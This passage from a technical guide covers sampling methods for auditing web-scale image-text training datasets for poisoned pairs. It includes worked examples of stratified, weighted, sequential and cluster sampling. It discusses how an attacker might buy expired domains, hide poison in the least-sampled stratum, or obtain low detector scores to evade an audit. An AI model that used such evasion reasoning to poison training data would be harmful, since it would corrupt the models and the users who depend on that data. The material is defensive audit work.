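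For a design number of 40,000, the two-stage design saves no inspection work unless the auditor trusts the scan enough to skip the unflagged sample. It saves more on smaller attacks. By rechecking 12,600 flagged pairs and inspecting 30,000 unflagged ones, the auditor has a 95% chance of detecting an attack of 1,000 poisoned pairs of a kind the scan catches 95% of the time. The same work gives at least a 95% chance of detecting an attack of 40,000 pairs of any kind the inspectors can recognise. At five seconds per pair, it takes about 59 hours, compared with 11 months for a random sample of 1.2 million.

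Almost all of the 12,600 flagged pairs will be clean, so an inspector who wrongly confirmed one clean pair in 1,000 would produce about 13 false finds. Any pair that looks poisoned at first glance therefore needs a second, slower check before it counts as poisoned.

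## Stratified and risk-weighted samples

In *stratified sampling*, the auditor divides the dataset into parts, called *strata*, then takes a separate random sample from each. A simple case is drawing one sample from the pairs that a detector flagged and another from the rest. If the poison is concentrated in one stratum and the auditor knows which, the sample can be more than a hundred times smaller than one drawn from the whole dataset, but it can miss all the poison if the auditor guesses the wrong stratum.

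### Properties for dividing the data

To stratify the dataset, the auditor needs a property that a program can look up for every pair. Pairs with missing information should get their own stratum, because otherwise they have no chance of being selected.

| Property | Where the auditor finds it | Poison it could concentrate |
|---|---|---|
| Domain history | Registration records | Images swapped after someone bought a lapsed domain |
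| Change since indexing | Comparison with an older copy | Any image replaced after the index came out |
| Crawl date | Download logs | Images that an attacker served for a limited time |
| Source | Supplier or website | Poison from one dishonest or hacked source |
| Detector score | A full scan | Whatever the detector can recognise |

When an auditor samples a high-risk stratum more heavily, the chance of selecting each pair is still known, unlike when suspicious pairs are hand-picked. *Concepts for risk-based surveillance in the field of veterinary medicine* classes this method as probability sampling for that reason. The auditor can still make statistical statements about the whole dataset, as long as every stratum gets some of the sample.

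Against an attacker who buys expired domains, the obvious way to stratify is by domain history, specifically whether a domain has changed ownership since the index was made. Checking whether a domain is currently expired doesn't work, because a domain no longer appears expired once somebody buys it, and one that still appears expired isn't serving any images. A lapsed domain that someone registers again normally gets a new creation date in the public registration record, so a program can pick out the domains created after the index. This will miss domains that were sold without lapsing, as well as hacked websites.

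### When all the poison is in one stratum

Suppose that 2.8 million pairs in the running example are on domains that have changed owners. This is 0.7% of the data, about the share of LAION-400M's images that Carlini and colleagues found on expired domains. If all 40,000 poisoned pairs are among them, one pair in 70 in this stratum is poisoned, compared with one in 10,000 overall. The usual formula, with 2.8 million in place of 400 million, gives a sample of about 210.

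| Design number | Sample from the stratum | Time at five seconds per pair | Sample from the whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 210 | 17 minutes | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 8,400 | 12 hours | 1.2 million |
| 250 | 33,400 | 46 hours | 4.8 million |

The required sample is proportional to the stratum's share of the data, so sampling only from a large stratum saves little work. About 43% of LAION-400M's images had changed within months of its release. If all the poison were among those images, the smallest audit would still need 12,900 inspections.

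The saving disappears quickly as more of the poison falls outside the stratum. If the stratum contains half of the 40,000 poisoned pairs, the sample of 210 has a 78% chance of including at least one. If it contains a tenth, the chance is 26%. If it contains none, even inspecting the entire stratum wouldn't find any.

To calculate the detection probability for several strata, the auditor multiplies the chances of missing the poison in each one and subtracts the result from 1:

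P(find at least one) = 1 − (1 − Se₁ × n₁/N₁)^D₁ × (1 − Se₂ × n₂/N₂)^D₂ × …

In the first stratum, N₁ is the number of pairs, D₁ is the number of poisoned pairs, n₁ is the number of inspected pairs, and Se₁ is the detector's sensitivity. The calculations below assume a sensitivity of 100%.

A simple random sample of 30,000 pairs contains about 210 from the stratum, so it has the same 95% chance of detecting poison there. The other 29,790 inspections can detect poison in the rest of the dataset, which an auditor who inspects only the 210 would miss.

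### Dividing the inspections among strata

*Proportional allocation* gives each stratum the same share of the sample as it has of the dataset. It behaves almost exactly like a simple random sample if the strata are all similar.

*Neyman allocation* gives the most precise estimate of the total number of poisoned pairs for a fixed number of inspections. It makes each stratum's share of the sample proportional to N_h × S_h, where N_h is the stratum's size, S_h = √(p_h × (1 − p_h)) is its standard deviation, and p_h is its poisoning rate. A stratum whose pairs are all clean or all poisoned needs few inspections because there is no variation within it.

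For finding a single case, the expected number of finds is what matters. Each inspection adds the poisoning rate of its stratum to that number, so the auditor should take every pair from the stratum with the highest rate until it runs out. Suppose 20,000 poisoned pairs are on the domains that changed hands and 20,000 are elsewhere. The three approaches then compare as follows:

| Allocation | Share of sample from the changed domains | Sample for 95% detection | Standard error of estimated *D*, 30,000 inspected |
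|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0.7% | 30,000 | 23,000 |
| Neyman | 7.7% | 5,000 | 17,600 |
| Highest rate only | 100% | 420 | no estimate for the rest |

Neyman allocation assigns far fewer samples to the high-risk stratum than an allocation designed to find one poisoned example, because half of the uncertainty about the total number of poisoned examples comes from outside that stratum. It reduces the standard error only modestly here, by about a quarter.

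The best allocation also depends on the poisoning rates, which the auditor doesn't know. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, faced a similar problem when estimating how many toxic comments a simple filter had missed, using some 1.7 million comments from news sites. They grouped the comments by a classifier's score and labelled a small pilot sample from each group to approximate the best allocation. At best, stratification halved the number of labels needed to estimate the rate to within 20%. A poor classifier makes the strata less useful but doesn't bias the estimate, since people still label the sampled comments.

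However, 4.1% of the comments that got past the filter were toxic, about 400 times the highest poisoning rate in the running example. A pilot of 100 pairs per stratum would usually contain no poison outside a very concentrated stratum. Wei and colleagues add one imaginary positive and one imaginary negative to each pilot so that no stratum gets an estimate of zero. If none of the pilots contain poison, every stratum gets the same estimated rate, and the auditor returns to proportional allocation.

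Veterinarians often have evidence about which animals are more likely to be infected. *Monitoring of chronic wasting disease (CWD) (IV)* gives an example in which animals in a high-risk group are five times as likely to be infected. Taking 80% of the sample from that group instead of 10% cuts the required number of animals from 50 to 17. Nobody has comparable figures for poisoned web data, because there are too few confirmed attacks to show which domains or suppliers are riskier. The auditor has to guess the relative risks from how an attack might work.

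### An attacker who knows the plan

An attacker, unlike a disease, might know the sampling plan. A survey of inspection games defines the problem as verifying that another party follows the rules when that party may want to break them. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) adds that the inspector wants both to deter violations and to detect them quickly. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) covers data verification, where the other party can manipulate the data to hide what it has done.

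Let f_h = n_h/N_h be the *sampling fraction* in stratum *h*, the share of its pairs that the auditor inspects. When the fractions are small, the chance of missing everything is about

exp(−(f₁ × D₁ + f₂ × D₂ + …))

An attacker placing *D* poisoned pairs wants the sum in the exponent to be as small as possible. If poisoned pairs are equally easy to place in every stratum, and the stratum with the lowest sampling fraction, f_min, has room for all of them, the attacker's best strategy is to put them all there. The detection probability is then 1 − exp(−D × f_min).

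The auditor should therefore make f_min as large as possible. With *n* inspections, the average sampling fraction is *n*/*N*. The lowest fraction can't be higher than this average, and equals it only when all the fractions are the same. So uniform sampling is the *minimax* choice, meaning it has the best worst case. Its guarantee holds even if the attacker knows everything except the random numbers.

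The table compares three ways to allocate 38,400 inspections, or about 53 hours of work. The mixed plan takes 8,400 pairs from the domains that changed owners and 30,000 from the rest.

| Poisoned pairs and their location | Uniform | Mixed | Changed domains only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000, all on changed domains | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 40,000, spread evenly | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 40,000, all elsewhere | 98% | 95% | 0% |
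| 1,000, all on changed domains | 9% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000, all elsewhere | 9% | 7% | 0% |

The mixed plan is the best of these for most auditors. It loses two or three percentage points in the worst cases but gains 86 against a small attack through purchased domains. An attacker who knows about the plan can still hide 1,000 pairs elsewhere, but the uniform plan would probably miss those too.

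Pushing an attacker to another route is useful if that route is more expensive. Suppose an undetected attack with 1,000 pairs is worth $10,000 to the attacker and costs $100 through expired domains or $5,100 by other means. The attacker will prefer expired domains unless detection is at least 50 percentage points more likely there, which would cancel the $5,000 saving. With 30,000 inspections outside the stratum of changed domains, the detection probability there is 7%, so it needs to be 57% inside the stratum, which takes about 2,400 inspections. Beyond that point, this attacker would switch routes, and more inspections of the changed domains would help only against attackers who don't know the sampling plan or can't afford the alternative.

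Inspectors may also recognise poison better in some strata than in others. The attacker then targets the stratum where the sampling fraction multiplied by the inspectors' sensitivity is lowest. Suppose inspectors catch 95% of the poisoned pairs they see with English captions but only 50% of those in other languages. The sampling fraction for the other languages should then be 1.9 times as high, although it is tempting to inspect more of the captions that are easiest to read.

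According to *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations For IAEA Safeguards*, the International Atomic Energy Agency usually assumes that someone has diverted one "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly enough for a bomb. It calculates the chance of finding at least one defective item under a range of scenarios, from large amounts missing from a few items to small amounts missing from many, and reports the lowest. A dataset auditor could likewise calculate the detection probability for each plausible placement of the poison and report the lowest next to the design number.

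*Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) summarises a game by Avenhaus and Kilgour in which one inspector has a fixed amount of time to inspect two parties. The inspector should divide the time between both if each extra hour adds less to the detection probability than the hour before, and spend it all on one party chosen at random if each hour adds more. Looking at random image-text pairs fits the first case. Training a model to expose a hidden trigger may be closer to the second, because a model trained on too little of a supplier's data may not learn the trigger at all. An auditor who can't do this for every supplier could choose one at random and train on all of its data.

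When data arrive in many deliveries, the timing of audits matters. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes a game in which an inspector has fewer inspections than there are periods, and the other party can count the inspections used. Once they run out, a violation is safe. While some remain, both sides do best to act at random. If the inspector can commit to a random plan in advance, the other party obeys the rules for as long as inspections remain. A developer could likewise announce the chance that each delivery will get a full audit, keep secret which deliveries will be audited, and avoid spending the year's audit budget too early. This is more likely to deter a supplier with a contract to lose than to deter an anonymous domain buyer.

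Dahan, Sela and Amin (2017), in *Network Inspection for Detecting Strategic Attacks*, set a target for the expected share of attacks detected and look for a random inspection plan that reaches it with the fewest detectors.

### A floor for every stratum

A sample cannot find poison in a stratum whose sampling fraction is zero. A stratum can end up with a fraction of zero by accident, even under proportional allocation. In the running example, a website with 10,000 pairs would be allocated 0.75 of a pair in a sample of 30,000. If the auditor makes that website its own stratum and rounds down, none of its pairs will be sampled. Merging small strata before sampling solves this.

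*Using scenario tree modelling for targeted herd sampling* (Blickenstorfer, Schwermer and colleagues, 2011) describes a Swiss survey designed to show that cattle were free of infectious bovine rhinotracheitis, a viral disease. The survey was meant to have a 99% chance of detecting the disease if 0.2% of the country's 52,176 cattle farms had it. Experts estimated how much five factors, such as importing cattle or being near the border, raised a farm's risk. Sampling only farms with all five factors would have required at most 58 farms, but only one such farm existed.

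They therefore combined two samples. A random sample of 1,158 farms had a 90% chance of detecting the disease, and a sample of 83 farms from the highest-risk strata also had a 90% chance. Both samples would miss the disease only 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), which gives the required 99% chance of detection. The survey needed 1,241 farms instead of the 2,259 needed with ordinary stratified random sampling, and its full cost fell by 40%. For a second disease with weaker risk factors, the cost fell by only 8%.

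In the running example, a random sample of 23,000 pairs has a 90% chance of detecting at least one of 40,000 poisoned pairs, wherever they are in the dataset. Adding 160 pairs from the changed domains raises this to 99% if all the poison is there. Only the 99% figure depends on the experts' guesses about risk. A simple random sample would need 46,000 pairs to reach 99% regardless of where the poison was.

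### Giving each pair its own weight

The auditor can also give each pair a weight based on a risk score and draw pairs with probabilities proportional to their weights, instead of sorting them into a few strata. An estimate of *D* then has to correct for the weights, as it does when the auditor samples training showings instead of pairs.

If the auditor draws with replacement and p_i is the chance of selecting pair *i* on a single draw, the *Hansen–Hurwitz estimator* is

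estimated D = (1/n) × the sum of 1/p_i over the poisoned pairs drawn

If the auditor draws without replacement, the *Horvitz–Thompson estimator* uses π_i, the chance that pair *i* ends up anywhere in the sample:

estimated D = the sum of 1/π_i over the poisoned pairs in the sample

In both stratified and risk-weighted samples, an image-text pair that was unlikely to be drawn counts for more, because it represents many similar pairs that the auditor didn't draw.

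If the auditor makes each pair on a changed domain 50 times as likely to be drawn as a pair elsewhere, about 7,800 of 30,000 draws fall on the changed domains. Each poisoned pair found there counts as about 360 pairs, and each one found elsewhere counts as about 17,900. Finding ten poisoned pairs on the changed domains and one elsewhere would give an estimate of about 21,500 poisoned pairs, whereas ignoring the weights would give 147,000. The corrected estimate is very uncertain because most of it comes from the one pair found elsewhere.

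The *effective sample size* measures how much precision the unequal weights cost. If a_i is 1/p_i for each pair drawn, poisoned or clean, it is

(sum of a_i)² / (sum of a_i²)

For a property unrelated to the weights, the 30,000 draws are equivalent to about 22,500 draws from a simple random sample. If 40,000 poisoned pairs are all outside the changed domains, the detection probability falls from 95% to 89%.

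Making each pair's chance of selection proportional to its probability of being poisoned can be no better than choosing at random. Press (2009) showed this in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, for a search for one wrongdoer in which checkpoints may stop the same person many times. Sampling in proportion to suspicion wastes checks on the same innocent people, and the best rule is to sample in proportion to the square root of the probability.

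The result depends on repeated checks, which an auditor with a list can avoid. Hoogstrate and Klaassen (2013), in *Information weighted sampling for detecting rare items in finite populations*, compare 16 versions of the search. If the searcher can put the items in order and always recognises the right one, it is best to start with the most suspicious and work down. Suppose the running example has a single poisoned pair, with a 50% chance of being on a changed domain. The average number of inspections needed to find it would be:

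| Method | Average inspections |
|---|---|
| Random draws with repeats, uniform | 400 million |
| Random draws with repeats, proportional to probability | 400 million |
| Random draws with repeats, square-root rule | 233 million |
| Random order without repeats | 200 million |
| Changed domains first, without repeats | 101 million |

Hoogstrate and Klaassen assume that the probabilities are correct, and neither analysis allows the wrongdoer to react to the search. They also rule out any method that never inspects items below some level of suspicion, because any item with a positive probability could be the one being sought.

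### Pinterest's daily sample

In Pinterest's system for measuring forbidden content, Dobi and colleagues weight each item by its views times a risk score from the site's safety models. They add a small constant to the score so that no item has zero weight, and give items without a score a typical one, such as the day's median.

The program draws the sample in a single pass. For each item, it picks a random number *U* between 0 and 1 and divides −log(*U*) by the item's weight. It keeps the items with the smallest results, which tend to be those with high weights. An auditor could use this method on 400 million image-text pairs without sorting them or holding the whole list in memory.

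Over a year of daily use, adding the risk score to the weights raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11, depending on the policy. The same sample can also give separate estimates for different countries or parts of the site, and in a dataset audit it could give one for each supplier.

Stronger weighting isn't always better. In a simulation with 300,000 items, Dobi and colleagues raised the risk score to different powers before multiplying:

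| Power of the risk score | Violations in the sample | Effect on the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (score ignored) | 0.5% | baseline |
| 1 | 1.9% | about 46% narrower than baseline |
| 2 | not given | about 15% narrower than with a power of 1 |
| 4 | 20% | 2.9 times as wide as with a power of 1 |

With a power of 4, the effective sample size dropped to about 1% of the actual sample size, and a few low-scoring items with very large corrections dominated the estimates. When the researchers made the scores less accurate, the estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, but the interval became up to 63% wider. The effective sample size barely changed even though the interval widened, so the researchers also track the number of violations found.

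Pinterest's small constant keeps the estimate unbiased, but it would not protect a dataset against an attacker who can get low risk scores. Suppose the average score in the running example is 0.2 and all 40,000 poisoned pairs score almost zero, so their sampling weight is about one millionth, the constant used in the simulation. A sample of 30,000 would include a poisoned pair in about one audit in 67,000. That audit would estimate about 2.7 billion poisoned pairs, more than six times the size of the dataset, and all the others would estimate zero. The average would be the correct 40,000, but almost every audit would miss the poisoning. For detection, every pair needs a minimum sampling fraction large enough for the audit to find the design number without help from the risk scores.

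### Sampling the best-known websites

An auditor short of time might check only the largest or most popular websites, as security researchers routinely do. *You Get What You Sample* (Zhang, Yang and Pellegrino, 2026), a paper at the security conference CCS, reviewed 107 web studies that used samples and found that 87 took the top-ranked sites.

To measure the effect, they checked 500,000 domains from Tranco, a popularity ranking, for security flaws such as missing protections and faulty encryption settings. They then compared the results from different samples with the result for the full list, repeating each random method 50 times at every sample size. On the full list, taking the top-ranked sites typically gave an error of 2.6 percentage points, and at most 8.7, while the typical error for simple random, systematic and stratified samples was less than 0.3. On shorter lists of 10,000 to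 100,000 domains, the error from taking the top-ranked sites reached 10.6 points. Individual small random samples could still be several points off, but they were too high about as often as too low.

Stratifying by popularity didn't improve on simple random sampling because the share of domains with at least one flaw varied little, staying between 35% and 43% in every popularity band. Stratifying a dataset by a property unrelated to poisoning wouldn't help either.

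Combining the top sites with a random sample of the rest also gave biased estimates, and it took many random draws to dilute the error from the top sites. Pooling two samples with different sampling fractions and ignoring the weights causes this bias. Horvitz–Thompson weights would remove it by counting each top site once and letting each sampled site from the rest represent many. An auditor can therefore inspect every pair from a few important sources, as long as the calculation treats those sources as a separate stratum.

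The comparison also covered 24.8 million hosts from Common Crawl, the archive behind LAION-400M. These hosts have no comparable popularity ranking, so Zhang and colleagues tested only simple random sampling on them, which was again unbiased. But random samples from Tranco underestimated the rate among the Common Crawl hosts by about 30%, and larger samples didn't help. One type of flaw affected 16.4% of the Common Crawl hosts but only 0.4% of the Tranco domains.

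## Sequential and adaptive samples

An auditor who fixes the sample size at 30,000 pairs has to keep inspecting even if ten of the first 500 are poisoned, when the rest of the sample is very unlikely to change the decision to reject the dataset. In a *sequential* design, the auditor uses the results so far to decide when to stop. In an *adaptive* design, the auditor also uses them to decide where to look next, for example by checking other images from the same website as a poisoned one. Stopping early can save a lot of work, and checking related pairs can show how large an attack is, but neither makes the auditor more likely to find a first poisoned pair.

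### Stopping at the first find

When the acceptance number is zero, the simplest sequential rule is to stop at the first confirmed poisoned pair. In the running example, if the dataset contains 40,000 poisoned pairs and the planned sample is 30,000 pairs, the auditor inspects about 9,500 pairs on average. The consumer's risk stays at 5%, because the dataset can pass only if all 30,000 sampled pairs are clean. If the dataset has no poisoned pairs, the auditor always has to inspect the full sample.

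Stopping at the first find biases the usual estimate of *D* upward, though. If the auditor divides one by the number of pairs inspected, the result averages about nine times the true poisoning rate, because a lucky early find gives a very high estimate. A find at the 100th pair would give an estimate of four million poisoned pairs. An auditor who wants an estimate should finish the planned sample.

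### Wald's test

The standard sequential rule is the *sequential probability ratio test*, which Wald (1945) set out in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. Unlike double sampling, it lets the auditor decide after every pair.

The auditor chooses two poisoning rates and an acceptable risk of error at each. Here the lower rate, p₀, is 0.001% (4,000 poisoned pairs), which should pass, and the higher rate, p₁, is 0.01% (40,000), which should fail. Both risks are 5%. After *n* pairs with *x* finds, the auditor calculates how much more likely this result is at the higher rate than at the lower one:

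ratio = (p₁/p₀)^x × ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))^(n − x)

The likelihood ratio starts at 1. Each poisoned pair multiplies it by 10 and each clean pair by about 0.99991. The auditor rejects the dataset if the ratio reaches 19 and accepts it if the ratio falls to 1/19.

The two risks set the number 19, which is 0.95 divided by 0.05. Any run of inspections that ends in rejection is at least 19 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one. If such runs happen 95% of the time at the higher rate, they can happen at most 5% of the time at the lower rate. The same argument for runs that end in acceptance gives 1/19.

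Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. Each poisoned pair adds 2.303, each clean pair subtracts 0.00009, and the limits are 2.944 and −2.944. If no poisoned pairs turn up, the auditor can accept after 2.944/0.00009 pairs, or about 32,700. Each poisoned pair delays acceptance by about 25,600 pairs.

| Poisoned pairs found | Reject if all were among the first | Accept if there are no more by |
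|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 32,700 |
| 1 | – | 58,300 |
| 2 | 18,500 | 83,900 |
| 3 | 44,000 | 109,500 |

The average sample size is the logarithm's average end point divided by its average change per pair. At the lower rate, the test ends at −2.944 in 95% of cases and at 2.944 in 5%, so the average end point is −2.65. The average change is −0.000067 per pair, which gives about 39,600 pairs. At the higher rate, the average end point is 2.65 and the average change is 0.00014 per pair, which gives about 18,900 pairs.

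These averages are too low because they assume that the ratio ends exactly on a limit. Finding a single poisoned pair multiplies the ratio by 10, which can raise it well past 19. An exact calculation gives averages of about 41,700 pairs at the lower rate and 24,800 at the higher. The overshoot also makes the test less likely to reject a dataset, so one at the lower rate fails only about 2.4% of the time.

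A fixed sample that keeps both risks within 5% needs 63,000 pairs and an acceptance number of two. Wald's test needs about a third fewer pairs on average at the lower rate and 60% fewer at the higher. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average at either rate. The saving is smaller between the two rates. With 15,600 poisoned pairs in the dataset, the evidence favours neither rate, and the test takes about 53,000 pairs on average. About a quarter of such audits need more than 63,000.

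The order of inspection also matters more than in a fixed sample. An auditor might sort the drawn pairs by shard to open fewer files, which is harmless if every pair is inspected. But if the audit can stop after 32,700 pairs, those in the later shards may never be seen. The auditor should therefore put the whole list in random order once and inspect it from the top.

BSI's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* allows sequential plans for a single large lot with a small expected share of defects, which describes most web datasets. However, like any plan with an acceptance number above zero, Wald's test can accept a dataset even after a poisoned pair is found, which is a weakness when the poison is deliberate. Inspecting up to 30,000 pairs and stopping at the first poisoned one is stricter and takes less work.

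Wald's test is a better choice for accidental faults. To distinguish a 1% rate of mismatched captions from a 2% rate, it needs on average about half of the 1,570 pairs that the fixed plan requires.

### How repeated checks break a confidence limit

Suppose an auditor wants to show that the dataset in the running example has fewer than 40,000 poisoned pairs. The first 30,000 pairs inspected include one poisoned pair, so the 95% upper limit on the total is 63,000. The auditor keeps inspecting pairs and recalculating the limit, planning to stop as soon as it falls below 40,000.

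But suppose the dataset really has 40,000 poisoned pairs. At any single sample size chosen in advance, the limit has only a 5% chance of being too low. An auditor who checks repeatedly gets a new chance of error each time:

| Pairs inspected | Finds allowed | Chance of first passing at this check | Total chance of having passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 47,400 | 1 | 2.6% | 7.6% |
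| 63,000 | 2 | 1.8% | 9.4% |
| 157,000 (tenth check) | 9 | 0.6% | 15.6% |

Three checks nearly double the risk of wrongly passing the dataset, and ten triple it. The auditor would still report 95% confidence at the end, and a reader could not tell from the last calculation that there had been earlier attempts.

The problem arises when an auditor can keep sampling after a bad result and stop after a good one. Stopping at the first poisoned example doesn't cause this problem, because the dataset then has only one chance to pass.

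### Confidence sequences

A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one after each inspection, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. For ordinary confidence intervals, the 95% chance applies to each sample size separately. With a confidence sequence, the auditor can check the results after every pair and stop for any reason, and the 95% guarantee still holds.

*Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) gives a method for yes-or-no data. The auditor starts with a prior for *D* and updates it after checking each pair. For every possible value of *D*, a program divides the prior probability by the current posterior probability and rules out the value if this ratio reaches 20.

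This works because the ratio for the true value of *D* behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. It starts at 1, and its expected value after the next draw is always its current value. A gambler who starts such a game with $1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, a result known as Ville's inequality. There is therefore at least a 95% chance that the program never rules out the true value. Once the program rules out a value, it can exclude that value permanently.

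The guarantee holds even if the prior is wrong, but the auditor has to choose the prior before seeing the data, and a poor choice widens the intervals. With the Beta(1, 9,999) prior from the earlier Bayesian example, the upper limit after 30,000 clean pairs is about 58,000 poisoned pairs, compared with 40,000 for a fixed sample. It falls below 40,000 after 47,400 pairs if all are clean, or after about 72,000 if one is poisoned.

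Waudby-Smith and Ramdas suggest a uniform prior for people who have no idea of the answer. With that prior, the auditor would need a large sample here, about 149,000 clean pairs, to get the limit below 40,000. *Gambling-Based Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Vectors* (2024) describes a related method that always gives tighter intervals than the 2020 method.

Such a method is useful to election auditors, who want to stop counting as soon as the result is clear. *RiLACS* (Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas, 2021) applies confidence sequences to *risk-limiting audits*, which limit the chance of confirming a wrong result. Officials draw ballots at random and update the interval for the winner's share after each one. They confirm the result once the whole interval lies above one half. They can keep sampling after that for extra assurance without raising the risk.

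In a simulated audit of the 2019 Canadian election in Waterloo, Ontario, the reported winner had 31,085 of 63,708 votes. The method confirmed the win over every other candidate after only about 160 ballots because the winner was far ahead. A sample of 160 image-text pairs gives almost no information about a poisoning rate of 0.01%.

If an election audit never reaches a clear answer, officials count every ballot by hand and learn the true result. Nobody can check 400 million pairs by hand. A dataset auditor should therefore set a maximum sample size in advance and refuse to accept the dataset if the upper confidence limit on the share of poisoned pairs is still too high when the sample reaches that size.

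### Searching around each find

Once a random sample has turned up a poisoned pair, the next question is how many others belong to the same attack. Poisoned pairs often share a source, so the best place to look is usually nearby. *Adaptive Cluster Sampling* (Thompson, 1989; published as a journal article in 1990) gives a formal method for this search. Thompson had in mind surveys of rare birds, where observers who see one at a site often see more at the next site.

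For a dataset, the steps are:

1. Define what makes two pairs neighbours before inspecting anything. They might share a domain, have nearly identical images or have very similar captions.
2. Draw a simple random sample and inspect it.
3. For each poisoned pair, inspect all its neighbours.
4. If any of those are poisoned, inspect their neighbours too, and continue until no new poisoned pairs appear.
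5. Estimate the total with weights that correct for the extra inspections.

The neighbour relation must work in both directions. Counting every image above a similarity of 0.95 as a neighbour meets this requirement, but counting the ten most similar images doesn't, because image A can be among the ten closest to B without the reverse being true. Using several relations together helps the search move between websites. For instance, a repeated caption could lead from one expired domain to another that the same attacker bought.

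Thompson calls a group of poisoned pairs that lead to one another a *network*. If a network has *m* pairs and the first sample has *n* pairs, the chance that the sample hits the network is

π = 1 − C(N − m, n)/C(N, n)

The auditor estimates *D* by dividing the size of each network found by its π and adding up the results. This is a Horvitz–Thompson estimate that treats each network as a single item. Clean neighbours inspected along the way don't enter the estimate.

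In an example dataset of ten pairs, three are poisoned and share one domain, while the other seven are clean and on separate domains. The auditor draws two pairs at random. Of the 45 possible samples, 24 include at least one poisoned pair, so π is 24/45, or 53%. With any of those 24 samples, the auditor checks the poisoned pair's whole domain and finds all three.

| First two draws | Possible samples | Pairs inspected in total | Estimate without weights | Weighted estimate |
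|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both clean | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| One poisoned | 21 | 4 | 7.5 | 5.6 |
| Both poisoned | 3 | 3 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Average | | 3 | 4.2 | 3 |

The unweighted estimate averages 4.2, which is too high because the auditor deliberately looked where the poison was. The weighted estimate averages exactly 3.

The bias is far worse in a large dataset. Suppose 30,000 random draws from the running example include one poisoned pair, and a search of its domain then reveals 1,000 in all. Treating everything inspected as a random sample would give an estimate of about 13 million poisoned pairs, while the weighted estimate is about 13,800.

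That estimate may still look odd when the auditor has counted only 1,000 pairs. The sample had a 7% chance of hitting a network of that size, so the estimate allows for other networks that the sample missed. If this network is the only one, 93% of audits would estimate zero, and the average across all audits would be correct. The auditor should also report the 1,000 confirmed pairs, since they are a minimum.

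### What the neighbour search can't do

The neighbour search begins only after a find, so the chance of a first find depends entirely on the random sample. In the ten-pair example, that chance is 53%, and the auditor inspects three pairs on average. Three random draws would find poison 71% of the time. In the running example, 30,000 random draws have only a 7% chance of finding any of the 1,000 poisoned pairs. To raise that chance, the auditor needs evidence available before the first find, such as a detector's scores or a domain's history. The search can also start from a known bad image, as in the neighbour search of LAION-5B described in the section on published audits.

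The method may not improve the estimate either. Thompson tested it on a map of 400 squares with clustered objects. When he recorded only whether each square had any objects, a first sample of ten squares led to about 18 inspections on average. The variance of the weighted estimate was 72% higher than with 18 squares drawn at random. The two methods had equal variance when the first sample was about 50 squares, an eighth of the map.

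Results were much better when he counted the objects in each square. In his example with the rarest and tightest clusters, the variance was between 7% and 36% of that from a random sample of the same average size. Checking neighbouring squares helps with counts because it reveals crowded squares. An image-text pair is either poisoned or not, so checking its neighbours improves the estimate less.

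The search is therefore mainly useful for cleaning up after a rejection. Inspecting a domain of 1,000 pairs takes less than an hour and a half at five seconds each. The search can become unmanageable on a large image host with millions of pairs, where sharing a domain is only weak evidence that pairs are related. The auditor may then have to stop before finding the whole network, and the weights can't be calculated without its full size. According to PNNL's *Adaptive Cluster Sampling for Estimating a Mean*, the first random sample still gives an unbiased estimate by the usual formulas, so the auditor should keep its results separate.

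### Starting with a pilot and expanding it

In their 2026 study of web security samples, Zhang and colleagues propose a rule for researchers who don't know how common a flaw is. They start with a random pilot of 1–2% of the websites and keep doubling it. Starting from 2%, the sample grows to 4%, 8%, 16% and so on, and each stage keeps the sites already checked. The researcher stops when three conditions hold:

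- The sample contains at least one flawed site.
- The estimate has changed by no more than 5% since the previous stage.
- The 95% interval extends no more than 5% of the estimate in either direction.

They ran this rule 1,000 times for each of three flaws. On the list of 500,000 popular domains, 23% had faulty cookie settings, and the rule always stopped after 4% of the list. A rarer flaw in how sites share data with other sites affected 0.58%, and the rule stopped after 65% of the list on average. Among the top 100,000 domains, the rule for that flaw stopped only after every domain had been checked.

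The rule checks an ordinary confidence interval at every stage. This did little harm in the tests, where at least 98% of the final estimates were within 5% of the true value. That is probably because the rule stops when an estimate is precise, whatever its value, while the auditor in the earlier example stopped only when the answer was favourable.

Applied to the running example, the rule would require these samples:

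| Poisoned pairs in the dataset | Expected in a 2% pilot | Usual stopping point | Pairs inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 800 | 4% | 16 million |
| 1,000 | 20 | 64% | 256 million |
| 250 | 5 | 100% | 400 million |
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 400 million |

The pilot alone contains eight million pairs, which would take about six person-years to inspect. It would have a 99% chance of including at least one of 250 poisoned pairs, so it is larger than the strictest detection audit needs. The later stages only make the count more precise, which matters little if one confirmed poisoned pair is enough to reject the dataset.

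The last row is the biggest problem. The rule never stops before the auditor finds a poisoned pair, so in a clean dataset the auditor would have to inspect every pair. Zhang and colleagues rarely face this problem, because the flaws they study affect thousands of sites and a program can check each one. With 1,000 poisoned pairs in 400 million, or 2.5 per million, the auditor needs a rule that can also end the audit when no poisoned pairs turn up.

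## Poisoned pairs that occur in clusters

Poisoned pairs usually come in *clusters*, groups of pairs that tend to be poisoned together, such as all pairs with images from one web domain. Clustering does not change the detection probability of a simple random sample of pairs, but it matters a great deal when an auditor inspects whole domains, relies on a detector with a blind spot, or wants to draw conclusions about data not yet collected.

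### Why poison is rarely scattered

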